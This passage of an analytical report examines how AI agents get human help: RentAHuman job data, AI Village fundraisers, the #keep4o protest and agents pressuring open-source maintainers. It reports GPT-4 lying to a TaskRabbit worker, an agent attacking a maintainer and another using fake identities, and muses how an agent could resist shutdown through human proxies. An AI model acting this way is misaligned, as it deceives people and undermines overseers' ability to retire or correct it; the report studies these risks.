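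Agents can operate at a larger scale than human workers because they don't sleep and an operator can copy a working agent in minutes. The busiest worker that Recorded Future observed was managing at least four identities. But somebody still has to supply each identity and receive each laptop. Chapman's scheme used 68 identities at 311 companies, including two abroad, or four to five companies per identity. An operator running a thousand copies of an agent would soon need more than 68 identities. Copies also tend to repeat one another's mistakes, and repetition exposed the group that Group-IB found.

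The greatest difference between these workers and an AI agent with no sponsor is that the workers have a state behind them. North Korea trains them, covers the cost of failed applications and has networks abroad to move the money. It also keeps many of its people out of reach of US authorities. Eight others charged along with the Wangs are outside the United States and still at large, according to The Korea Herald's *US jails men over IT worker ploy funding North Korea weapons*. The FBI reports that workers have also hired Americans to threaten companies and the hosts of laptop farms in person, which can frighten them into paying. An agent with no sponsor would start with none of this support, and could do little about a helper who kept the wages.

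However, North Korea's involvement is also a large part of why investigators look for these workers. The FBI searches houses across Texas because the workers' earnings pay for weapons. The police would be much less interested in an AI agent that sold logos under someone else's name, at least until they learned what the income was for.

Many of the clues that investigators and security companies found also came from the use of human workers, such as logins from the wrong country, answers read aloud without understanding, a manager's trip to China and a house full of labelled laptops. An agent has no home country and needs nobody to feed it answers in an interview, and on a freelance platform it might not need a company laptop. It would leave other kinds of traces, but employers who have learned to spot North Korean workers may not recognize them.

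All of this evidence comes from detected schemes, so the sample is biased. The five in the table earned about $27 million over roughly seven years, about a tenth of the lowest estimate for a single year. Part of the gap is because the estimates cover the whole world and may be too high, but most schemes have probably never reached a court. The best-hidden ones are missing from the record, and so are the clumsiest, because an employer who dismisses a suspicious worker after ten days seldom has a reason to call the FBI. The durations in the table, three to seven years, may therefore not be typical. But they show that an operation serving a hidden principal can deceive dozens of large companies for that long, even when its workers are people who make mistakes and the government has been warning employers about them since 2022.

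## RentAHuman: AI agents that pay people

An AI model got a stranger's help in a well-known test in early 2023, much as North Korean workers pay Americans to take drug tests and look after laptops for them. The Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit whose testing team later became METR, was checking whether an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether the client was a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

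OpenAI described the exchange in GPT-4's system card, a report on the model's risks, but gave few details of what the testers did. According to METR, the testers had no tool that would let the model use a web browser, so GPT-4 typed commands, such as which button to click, and a researcher carried them out and described the results. The testers also paid for the job and seem to have come up with the idea of using TaskRabbit, but GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. The test is therefore decent evidence that a model of that time might deceive a worker when the truth would get in the way, but almost no evidence about whether the model could have hired anyone alone.

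### How an agent hires someone

By 2026 an agent could hire people online without a researcher operating the website for it. Becher (2026) reports in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo built RentAHuman in a day and a half and launched it with Patricia Tani on 1 February. The site works much like TaskRabbit, except that the client can be a program. Somebody first connects an AI agent to the site's API or its Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. The agent can then search for workers by place, skill and hourly rate. It can write to a worker directly or post a job, which the site calls a bounty. The post gives the price per worker and the number of workers wanted, which may be one or several hundred. People apply, and the agent chooses among them.

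The client pays into escrow by card or in USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*. The agent releases the money once it accepts the worker's proof, usually a photograph that records the time or place, and the site keeps a share.

An agent that can read a photograph could handle this whole sequence on its own, but its owner can also restrict what it does. Sazabi, a service that links its users' agents to RentAHuman, warns that the connection can hire workers and trigger payments, and advises users to leave it in read-only mode unless they want that.

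Agents can also hire people without RentAHuman. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, found its painters on Yelp and its clerks through ordinary job advertisements. RentAHuman mainly saves an agent the phone calls and interviews, and gives it access to workers who don't mind being hired by software.

### Profiles and paid work

In December 2026, RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, claimed more than 787,000 profiles but gave no number for completed jobs. The company's best-known figure for those is from March, when Tani said workers had completed more than 5,500. Becher reports that the site had more than 590,000 registered workers at the time, so fewer than 1% could have completed a job, even if each job went to a different person.

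Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, retells an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit. Christopher Helm, a business informatics researcher, discovered that anyone could read RentAHuman's internal data without a password. In February he downloaded about 500,000 profiles. More than 400,000 were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings. Helm contacted hundreds of users, some of whom had paid $10 a month for a verified profile that was supposed to make agents notice them. None had received a job.

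Helm's zero and Tani's 5,500 could both be true. Tani gave her figure some weeks later, and the column of zeros may not have counted posted jobs, since the site's software has separate functions for booking a worker directly and for posting a job. The number of profiles is harder to defend. PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails* reports that a badly configured database exposed 187,714 email addresses in March. If that was the full list of users, fewer than a third of the registered workers were separate people.

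The most detailed independent evidence comes from Mehta and Deshkumar, who downloaded all 303 job posts publicly visible on 20 February. Together the posts offered 12,049 places. The homepage showed the same number of "bounties" that day, so the site may count each place as a job. The 11,300 open jobs it reported in March may also have been places.

Very few of these places were filled, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. Its text says that 295 of the 303 posts, or 97.4 percent, were at least partly filled. That must be a slip, because the next sentence uses 295 as the number of places filled, which would be 2.4 percent of the total. A table gives a fill rate of 0.8 percent. The text also gives 50,953 applications, while the table gives 29,953. The lower number is probably right, since it is the sum of the figures for the three ways of posting. With 29,953 applications and at most 295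 places filled, there were at least 100 applications for each filled place.

Some applicants may have worked without being paid. One of the two authors applied for a job that required following an Instagram page, did so, sent a screenshot as proof and never heard back. Escrow protects workers only after a client accepts them, so the client received the service before it owed anyone money. The authors think clients exploit this systematically, and point out that 35 of the 37 posts marked "completed" had no places filled. But this was only one trial, and clients may also have closed posts that were tests or that they had lost interest in.

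Growth has slowed since then. The site claimed 539,000 workers within about two weeks of its launch and added some 248,000 profiles over the next nine months. Its revenue is also a poor guide to how much work people do through it. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, backed the company in spring 2026. On its page for the company, *RentAHuman*, Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. The site charges workers $9.99 a month for a verified account, so about 2,000 subscriptions would bring in that much, and the early money may have come mainly from people looking for work.

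RentAHuman was still operating and offering new services ten months after its launch. Artificial Studio therefore now seems to go too far in concluding that the site was only ever a scheme to raise the price of its web address, which Liteplo had joked or boasted about on X.

### Who posts the jobs

Mehta and Deshkumar could tell how each post reached the site because posters get a different kind of identifier depending on how they log in. Of the 303 posts, 204 were made by people or programs using a browser, 52 came through API keys, and 47 came through MCP. The 99 posts made through API keys or MCP, 32.7 percent of the total, came from 28 accounts. These programmatic posts fell from about 39 percent of all posts in the first week to 24 percent afterwards.

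People can also post through an API themselves, or tell an agent exactly what to post, so the authors looked for further signs of automation:

- Programmatic posts came in bursts. The median gap between them was 240 seconds, compared with 2,021 seconds for posts made through the website. One MCP account made 20 posts with a median gap of 28 seconds, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".
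- Many posts had almost the same title as others. The authors found 55 groups of near-duplicates across the whole sample.
- Thirteen programmatic posts contained web links, some of which told workers to send their results straight to a program.

These signs make it likely that software sent many of the posts, but they don't reveal who decided to send them. A marketing assistant who uploaded twenty jobs from a spreadsheet would also produce bursts and near-identical titles. The most striking links also have another possible explanation. A project called GroundAssist asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours, and some of its posts gave an address that refers to whichever computer opens it. The paper reasonably treats this as a sign that no person had checked the posts. But a report sent to that address could not have reached GroundAssist, so the posts may have been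 a developer's unfinished tests.

Two accounts look more like agents acting for themselves. One, with the display names "Cursor Agent" and "User", posted seven software and design jobs, apparently from inside a program for writing code. The developer may not have known that the assistant was hiring people. If so, this was a gray-zone route, since nobody had authorised the agent to pass on its work. The other account, "Bubo Dangerson", offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body", and received 31 applications. The authors consider the speed and detail of these posts consistent with an autonomous agent, though a person could have asked an agent to do this as a joke.

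Applicants knew less about the posters than the researchers did. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", probably because this was a default setting that hardly anyone changed.

Reporters who tried to get work found people behind many of the jobs, usually with something to promote. WIRED journalist Reece Rogers, who describes his attempt in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), offered his services for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, he then applied for jobs himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He took a taxi to another job, putting up flyers for 50 cents each, but the contact changed the meeting point while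 he was on his way and then had no flyers to give him. Every job he tried turned out to be advertising for an AI start-up.

In March a bot called Klawfman offered $270 for somebody to release a lobster into the sea and film it. According to Futurism, a content creator named Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez did this but later complained that he had not been paid. The people running the bot replied that they had sent the money. Futurism also reports that none of this was strictly automated.

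Die Zeit looked into Memeothy, the bot the press cited most often as an AI employer. Three people who had said publicly that it hired them told the newspaper that they had contacted the bot first and made the deals in private messages on X. When the reporter wrote to Memeothy through RentAHuman, the replies took more than a week, which suggests that a person was writing them or at least deciding when to send them.

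There is little independent evidence on who has posted jobs or received payment since the summer. The company's pages suggest that it has moved towards ordinary business customers. Its text for Y Combinator describes collecting data for AI and robotics companies, such as recordings of household chores, and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. By December RentAHuman was offering sign-holding campaigns, user testing and design comparisons, and customers could choose a worker themselves or "let your AI agent make the match". Companies already buy such services from people through other websites. If most customers now choose the workers themselves, RentAHuman has become a fairly normal gig platform with an API, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked whether they do.

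### What the posts asked for

Workers could do the tasks in 91.7 percent of the 303 posts remotely, and only 14 posts required someone on site, according to the paper. Pay ranged from $1 to $1,000 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars, and the median was $25.

Mehta and Deshkumar separately read every post and marked those relevant to security. They disagreed on the relevance of 24 posts. After comparing their answers, they sorted the relevant posts into six kinds of abuse.

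| Kind of abuse | Posts | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for others | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending another person's job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | $10 | Photographing a glacier with its location |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | A request for help with one-time passcodes |
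| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link |

According to the paper's summary, all six kinds are for sale at a median of $25 per worker, but that figure covers every post on the site, including harmless ones. Most of the abusive jobs paid less.

Some of these posts were plainly requests for help with fraud. The post about interviews was for a native English speaker who would represent someone else's profile to an employer and in daily work afterwards, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". North Korean workers hire Americans for the same service, but the post doesn't show who was behind it. It came through the website, so a person probably wrote it. Artificial Studio also mentions a post offering workers $200 for each bank account they sold for money laundering.

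Other posts look harmless. The reconnaissance group includes the phone calls to the library and, apparently, an agent's request, quoted in full by Krook, for someone to hand "my human David" a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. The paper raises the concern that the same method could reveal when a building is empty or whether a certain person is there. One post asked a worker to find a named individual in San Francisco and approach them in person. This group makes up about a third of the abuse in the table, so the totals depend heavily on how suspicious the reader is of errands.

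The study also tests how easily the site could have caught these posts. It uses seven simple rules that look for signs such as shared passwords, requests to continue on WhatsApp or Telegram, and many openings at very low pay. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 posts, and the study counts 51 of these as abuse and one as a false alarm. It concludes that even basic screening would have caught the worst posts, and that the site apparently had none.

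The 51 cases do not match the table, where the six kinds add up to 35. Two posts are counted in two groups each, so the table covers only 33 distinct posts, and the other 18 are not explained. Depending on which total is right, about 11 to 17 percent of the posts were abusive. The rule for low pay and many places flagged 35 posts, far more than any other rule, and is also the most likely to flag clumsy but lawful marketing.

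The single false alarm is also less impressive than it sounds because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the posts, then tested them on the same posts. They would need a fresh sample to find out how well the rules work on other jobs. They also acknowledge that a poster could avoid the rules by rewording a request. Still, posts that openly ask for a hundred accounts are easy to spot, and their presence shows how little anyone was checking in the first weeks.

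Freelance sites had this kind of abuse before RentAHuman. The paper cites studies from 2011 and 2012 that found about 30 percent of jobs on Freelancer.com involved creating accounts, solving CAPTCHAs or manipulating social media. The definitions probably differ, but RentAHuman does not seem worse than an ordinary freelance site was fifteen years ago. It adds a convenient way for programs to place the orders.

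### When nobody meant the crime

Krook, who writes mainly about English law, argues that if an AI agent uses such a site to have people carry out a crime, there may be nobody to convict. The AI agent can divide a plan into errands so small that each is legal by itself. A worker who rents a van for a stranger may not know that it will be used in a bank robbery. Such a worker is an "innocent agent", and the law holds whoever arranged the crime responsible instead. Here the arranger is software, which cannot have criminal intent.

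Workers are safe only as long as they really don't know that they are helping with an offence. English courts require a helper to have known "the essential matters" of the offence, and a worker who suspects something and deliberately avoids asking may count as knowing. The person who phoned the library would be in no danger, but anyone who took the interview job would find it harder to claim they didn't know.

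Krook considers five situations: an agent that goes beyond a lawful instruction, a user who wants a crime committed, a user nobody can identify, a group of users, and a network of agents that give each other orders. For each, he assesses whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker are liable, giving 20 verdicts. He finds clear liability in only one, for the user who wanted the crime. Ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and he finds no liability in the other nine.

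This count overstates the problem. Five of the nine verdicts concern the AI agent, which the law treats as a product, and few people would say that justice had failed because a court could not convict a product. It would also be enough to hold one person responsible in each situation. Everyone escapes responsibility only when the workers know nothing and the user either intended no crime or cannot be found.

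Krook would close it with changes for everyone except the agent. He rejects punishing AI systems because a user could simply open a new chat and start again, and because penalising a whole model would affect every other copy of it. His proposals for the people involved are:

- Users would face strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, for risks that are common knowledge. He compares them to the keepers of dangerous animals, whom English law can hold liable when an animal escapes. Deliberately bypassing a model's safety measures to do harm could become a separate offence.
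- Developers would face strict liability for harm to society on a large scale. Courts could also infer a company's state of mind from its systems and procedures, as Australian law allows, so that they would not need to find one guilty manager.
- Workers would have to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents, for example by refusing to receive a large and unexplained transfer of money. They too would face strict liability for commonly known risks.

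The last proposal is the hardest to defend. A worker can't take special care with AI agents on a site that labels nearly every client "human", and nobody will spend an hour investigating a client for a $10 job. Krook himself notes that if the user is unknown, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, which would tempt them to find a way to hold the worker responsible. Strict liability would make that easier, and it would fall on people who earn very little from these jobs and often understand them least.

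A more basic objection is that the user is usually traceable. An agent needs money to hire people, and that money normally comes from an account in a person's name. According to Open Skill Index's *RentAHuman*, an agent must be linked to an operator's account to post jobs on the site or message workers. The operator may have paid by card, and the company behind the model may have kept the conversation containing the user's instructions. Krook accepts that such records can serve as evidence, and he calls the case of the criminal user straightforward. Andon Market, Truth Terminal and the GPT-4 test all had identifiable people behind them.

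If a human operator linked the account and funded the job on RentAHuman, a worker seeking payment can probably treat that operator as the client. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) says that no legal system recognises the hiring party as a person, which is true of the agent but not of a human operator.

Even if the operator is found, they may have had no criminal intent when the agent went beyond its instructions, and a prosecutor would have to show something like gross negligence. The victim might still win compensation, particularly once it is common knowledge that agents do such things, because the harm is then easier to foresee. Much of what Krook describes is a choice about whether unintended harm by an agent should lead to damages or to punishment, which the law already makes for cars and factories.

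His argument is strongest for an agent with no sponsor. PkgStats' *RentAHuman MCP Server* reproduces a set-up guide in which an agent can register itself instead of linking to an operator, which conflicts with the other description of the site. RentAHuman also accepts cryptocurrency, which an agent can hold in its own wallet. An agent that had earned or received cryptocurrency could perhaps hire a courier without giving anyone's name, though no confirmed case is known.

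Krook's reforms leave out the platform, although it is the easiest party to find. RentAHuman has an address in San Francisco, holds clients' money until the work is done and takes a share of the payment. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that it could label agents accurately, require a person's approval for risky posts, limit how fast an account can post, and stop clients from closing a job without either paying or formally rejecting the people who applied. Requiring the platform to know who funds each job would go further than any of these, and workers would not have to find out for themselves who or what had ordered a job before doing it.

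## People persuaded to act without pay

A platform that checks who funds each job cannot detect an agent that pays nobody. People have given AI systems money, time and public support without getting anything in return, and it is often unclear whether the system sought the help, let alone whether anyone had authorised it to.

### AI Village

AI Digest, a group that demonstrates what AI can do, runs a public experiment called the AI Village. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had suggested giving 100 AI agents a computer each, letting them pursue their own goals and streaming everything they did. AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* explains that the group tried this with four agents in spring 2025, for about two hours a day over 30 days. It told them to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could.

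The agents chose Helen Keller International, which gives out vitamin A supplements, and also collected for the Malaria Consortium. They used JustGiving, a fundraising website that passes donations on to charities, so they never held the money. On the last day, 9 May, the agents' appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, gave the totals as $1,481 from 17 supporters and $503 from 9. Together that was 28 percent of their $7,000 target. A summary on AI Digest's site, written by a language model, says they struggled with email forms and file sharing, and wrote documents to coordinate with each other when they should have been fundraising.

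AI Digest gave a newer group of agents much the same goal on 2 April 2026. It reports that the agents raised $510 and produced 29 campaign pages, a YouTube channel, two games and a poem.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Donors | 26, if nobody gave to both charities | 17 |
| Average per donor | About $76 | $30 |
| Could visitors talk to the agents? | Yes | No |

The newer agents were far more capable but had a smaller audience, which Tekofsky, in *More capable AI, less money raised*, gives as the main reason they raised less. In 2025 most of the money came from viewers, and visitors could join the agents' chat to prod and help them. By 2026 AI Digest had closed the chat to humans. Many people were also using agents at work by then, so an AI-run fundraiser was less of a novelty.

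One campaign in each year is too little to separate these causes, but greater ability evidently did not make up for the loss of helpers and curious onlookers. The donors were giving to established charities, and some probably wanted the experiment to succeed, so the sums are weak evidence of what people would give an AI agent for its own use.

The agents were open about what they were. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began a 2026 appeal for Doctors Without Borders by explaining that it was one of a group of AI agents run by AI Digest. This is sanctioned delegation, and anyone with doubts could watch the agents work. Agents in the Village have also sold merchandise, but those sales are not evidence of unpaid help, because the customers received goods for their money.

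Between the two fundraisers, AI Digest asked the agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco for *Resonance*, an interactive science fiction story. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents wrote the story, made the slides, website and sign-up form, and recruited a host. AI Digest's model-written timeline adds that the agents got bogged down searching for venues and invented a mailing list of 93 people.

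The agents needed a lot of help on the day of the event. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes running it in person. The day before, she had written to the agents that she was still waiting for their guide, and she went to the park without a confirmation. The slides reached her at 6:08 p.m., 22 minutes before she was due there, along with a QR code that did not work. She brought a laptop and, because phone reception in the park is poor, a satellite internet terminal. A friend of the project's developers handled the video stream. Free pizzas arrived while the agents were still working out how to order some.

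A hired worker might well have stayed at home until the instructions arrived. Volunteers who like a project tend to fill the gaps in it, so a clumsy agent gets more from their help than from the same hours of work by someone who does only what the job post says. Their initiative also makes it hard to tell how much of the event the agents organised.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for more than a year. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and withdrew the older model from most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers. In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT for good, and it did so on 13 February despite a larger protest. The first campaign had kept the model in service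 for about six more months.

Nobody had authorised GPT-4o to campaign for itself, and it could not post on X from inside ChatGPT, so it would have needed human proxies if it sought to stay in service. But the users who defended it may have been acting for themselves, because they liked the product.

Two studies have examined what the protesters wrote. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and labelled every post. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it as a tool, such as for work. Some 6 percent did both, while 59 percent fitted none of the study's categories. Even a better model would not have replaced GPT-4o for one user, who wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

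Lai also found that posts complaining about a loss of choice were more likely to demand rights. Among posts that explicitly mentioned a loss of choice, 31 percent used the language of rights, compared with 15 percent of the others. Just over half of the 31 posts that described the change with words such as "forced" or "imposed" used it. Expressions of grief and friendship showed no such pattern. The result fits a well-known finding in psychology that people resist more when someone visibly takes away a freedom, though 31 posts is a small sample.

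*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) follows the campaign for longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. About 40 percent of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
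| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |

These figures are provisional. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one in dispute, to sort the posts. So far one person has rechecked only the reasons in a sample of 200 posts, and Wu compared the results with the majority answer from five AI models. Agreement on the main reasons ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These scores are high enough to trust the general picture but not the exact order of the middle rows.

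The protesters were a small minority of ChatGPT's users. When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said that 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, as Lopez (2025) assumes in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, 0.1 percent would be 190,000 people, about thirty times the number of accounts in Wu's sample.

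### Posts written by chatbots

Adele Lopez's essay is mainly about people who post what their chatbots write. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and describes a common pattern. Typically, a user reports in April 2025 that an AI has "awakened". The user then introduces it on Reddit with a long statement in its voice, and the chatbot is soon writing nearly all of the account's comments. Some of these users and their chatbots spread prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots, while others campaign for AI rights. The great majority of the cases Lopez found began with GPT-4o.

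CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a Reddit post in which a chatbot called Nexis says that it, not the account's owner, wrote the text. The owner was acting as Nexis's human proxy, whatever they believed about it, because they posted something for Nexis that it could not post itself.

Lopez calls such characters parasitic when they harm the user, mostly by reinforcing false beliefs, and points out that parasites in nature need no intentions. Lopez also considers whether the characters are friends in a difficult position, or enemies creating favorable conditions for later AI systems. An enemy's strategies, according to the essay, could include preventing the retirement of particular models. Lopez thinks unplanned parasitism is the most likely explanation. Lopez writes that GPT-4o "inspired" the August campaign, perhaps by luck, but that future models will have evidence that the tactic works.

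The evidence for a link to the campaign is thin. Lopez gives no counts, and a search for accounts that fit a pattern will find them. Lopez also did not examine a sample of #keep4o posts, so the essay cannot show how many were written by a chatbot, and neither Lai nor Wu set out to measure this. Lopez does report that many people in these communities grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, so some of them probably joined the campaign.

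One commenter on the essay objected to the word "parasite", suggesting that people who believe a chatbot is a sentient being in trouble would help it out of altruism, however misguided, and that any account of their behaviour has to start from this belief. The commenter compared the essay to a description of Christians that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions what it claims. Lopez replied that the users' motives don't affect whether the characters behave like parasites, and that many users also enjoyed the inflated sense of importance that the chatbot had encouraged. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, examines what predictions follow from the comparison with parasites.

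Most of the evidence fits the simpler explanation that OpenAI took away something people liked, at first without warning, and they complained. OpenAI says that the users who wanted GPT-4o restored in August needed time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in Fortune, attributes the February protest partly to the newer model's colder personality. Changes to other products have caused similar grief. Lai recounts that when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users took the change as the death of their companion.

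The protesters' demands also suggest that GPT-4o was not directing the campaign. Of the posts in Wu's sample that made a demand, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42 percent called for access to GPT-4o. Only 3.5 percent called for long-term preservation or independent use, for example through publication of the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Publishing the weights would have made it impossible for OpenAI ever to fully retire GPT-4o, so a model directing the campaign for its own survival would presumably have pushed harder for that.

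The protesters' stated reasons can't establish whether their chatbots persuaded them to protest, because people who had been persuaded might give the same reasons. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment and cites one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can influence its users to oppose its retirement.

The model could have this influence without wanting anything. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. If a company rewards a model for answers that people enjoy, the model is likely to gain users who will defend it, just as a well-designed toy does. Unlike a toy, a chatbot can also discuss its own retirement and suggest what to do about it. OpenAI's conversation records could show whether GPT-4o brought up its retirement unprompted and urged people to act. Without such evidence,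 the best-supported view is that the users campaigned on their own behalf and the model sought nothing.

An agent that did want to avoid a shutdown could still learn from the August 2025 protest. At most a few thousand people, none of them paid by the model, got it six months of computing that would have been very expensive to buy. But a bigger protest in February 2026 achieved nothing after the company had made its decision.

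### Pressure on open-source maintainers

Open-source software depends on maintainers, many of them volunteers, who decide which changes to accept into a project. An agent that submits code is asking a maintainer to review it for free. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent responded with a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors.

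Shambaugh, who described the episode on his own blog, later wrote that an anonymous person had come forward as the agent's operator and denied telling it to attack him. An anonymous denial is weak evidence, but if it is true, the operator had authorised the agent to contribute code and not to attack anyone. The agent did not hide that it was an AI, since its complaint was about that. Harsh criticism of a maintainer is lawful if it is not defamatory. The case therefore belongs in or at the edge of the gray zone, mainly because nobody accountable had approved the post and Shambaugh had nobody to complain to.

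The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a more serious case in August 2026. An agent under test used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real project, who refused the code. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, all of them in 10 of its 122 test runs (about 8 percent). If the runs were independent and alike, the underlying rate of runs with such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 14 percent. That rate is weak evidence about agents in everyday use, which have other tasks and limits.

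The fake identities put this case outside the gray zone. Conduct in the gray zone, such as the Lisbon agent's sales, would be acceptable if an accountable person had authorised it and acted openly. But posing as several people misleads a maintainer about how many people want a change and how many have looked at it, and an employer's approval would not make that honest. The method also depends on the deception, because without the invented people the maintainer would see only one agent repeating its request.

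This maintainer was given false evidence about the decision itself, whereas clients who don't know they are dealing with an AI lack a fact about the seller, which may or may not matter to them. Deceiving the maintainer falls outside the gray zone, but that doesn't automatically make it a crime. Whether a court would punish it depends on the country and on what the deceiver stood to gain. Even where it is legal, it stops looking legitimate as soon as someone finds out who is behind the accounts.

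Unlike Shambaugh, the maintainer in the British case could at least turn to an identifiable organisation, the institute responsible for the test. Both maintainers refused, with little consequence for the agents. Human attackers have had more success with the same kind of pressure. In the XZ Utils case, which came to light in 2024, accounts that were probably fake pressed an overworked maintainer to accept a helper, who later planted a back door in the software.

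### AI against professional fundraisers

The Village's agents raised little money, but they had to find their own donors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited people for the persuaders to talk to. The team, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. They randomly assigned participants to chat by text with an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

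In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI models shifted these ratings more than any group of people did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | Further effect of AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
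| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

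In the fourth experiment, each participant received a real £1 bonus and, after a conversation of about ten minutes, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to explain what a donation achieves, and it talked to 1,528 people. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years talked to another 1,019. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour.

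People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is based on these figures, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with a margin of about 3.4 pence either way. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

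Participants earned about £12 an hour, so the researchers paid about £2 for ten minutes of their attention, more than nine times what the AI added to the average donation. An agent without a budget would have to get that attention for free, as the Village's agents did in 2025 when people came to watch them. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that a persuasive AI may be unable to reach the people it is supposed to persuade.

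The study does not show that an AI could persuade people to keep working for it. The donors gave away money that they had just received and had not expected to keep for long. Giving it to a famous charity took a moment and exposed them to no later risk. A person who holds an agent's money or lends it an account is at risk for as long as the arrangement lasts. The North Koreans' helpers wanted payment for taking that kind of risk, and many of Truth Terminal's followers sent it tokens in the hope of a profit.

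The effect on donations also seems to have faded. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave participants in the fourth experiment another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. They may have missed a small effect, since the results are compatible with people who had talked to the AI giving up to 5 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser. The AI's effect on attitudes lasted slightly better. Among participants in the earlier experiments who answered again, it had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

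The follow-up, though, measured how much of a conversation's effect remained after months without contact, and an agent that needed continuing help could keep in touch. Lai's and Wu's protesters had often talked to GPT-4o for months, and some of them kept campaigning after its retirement. They are better evidence of lasting loyalty than the donors, but most of their contributions were posts on X, a much smaller commitment than signing a lease or answering to a bank for someone else's money. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

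## How much adoption each route needs

GPT-4o and an early version of GPT-4 needed very different amounts of adoption to get human help. ChatGPT had many millions of users before a few thousand of them campaigned to keep GPT-4o. The early version of GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA before OpenAI had released the model.

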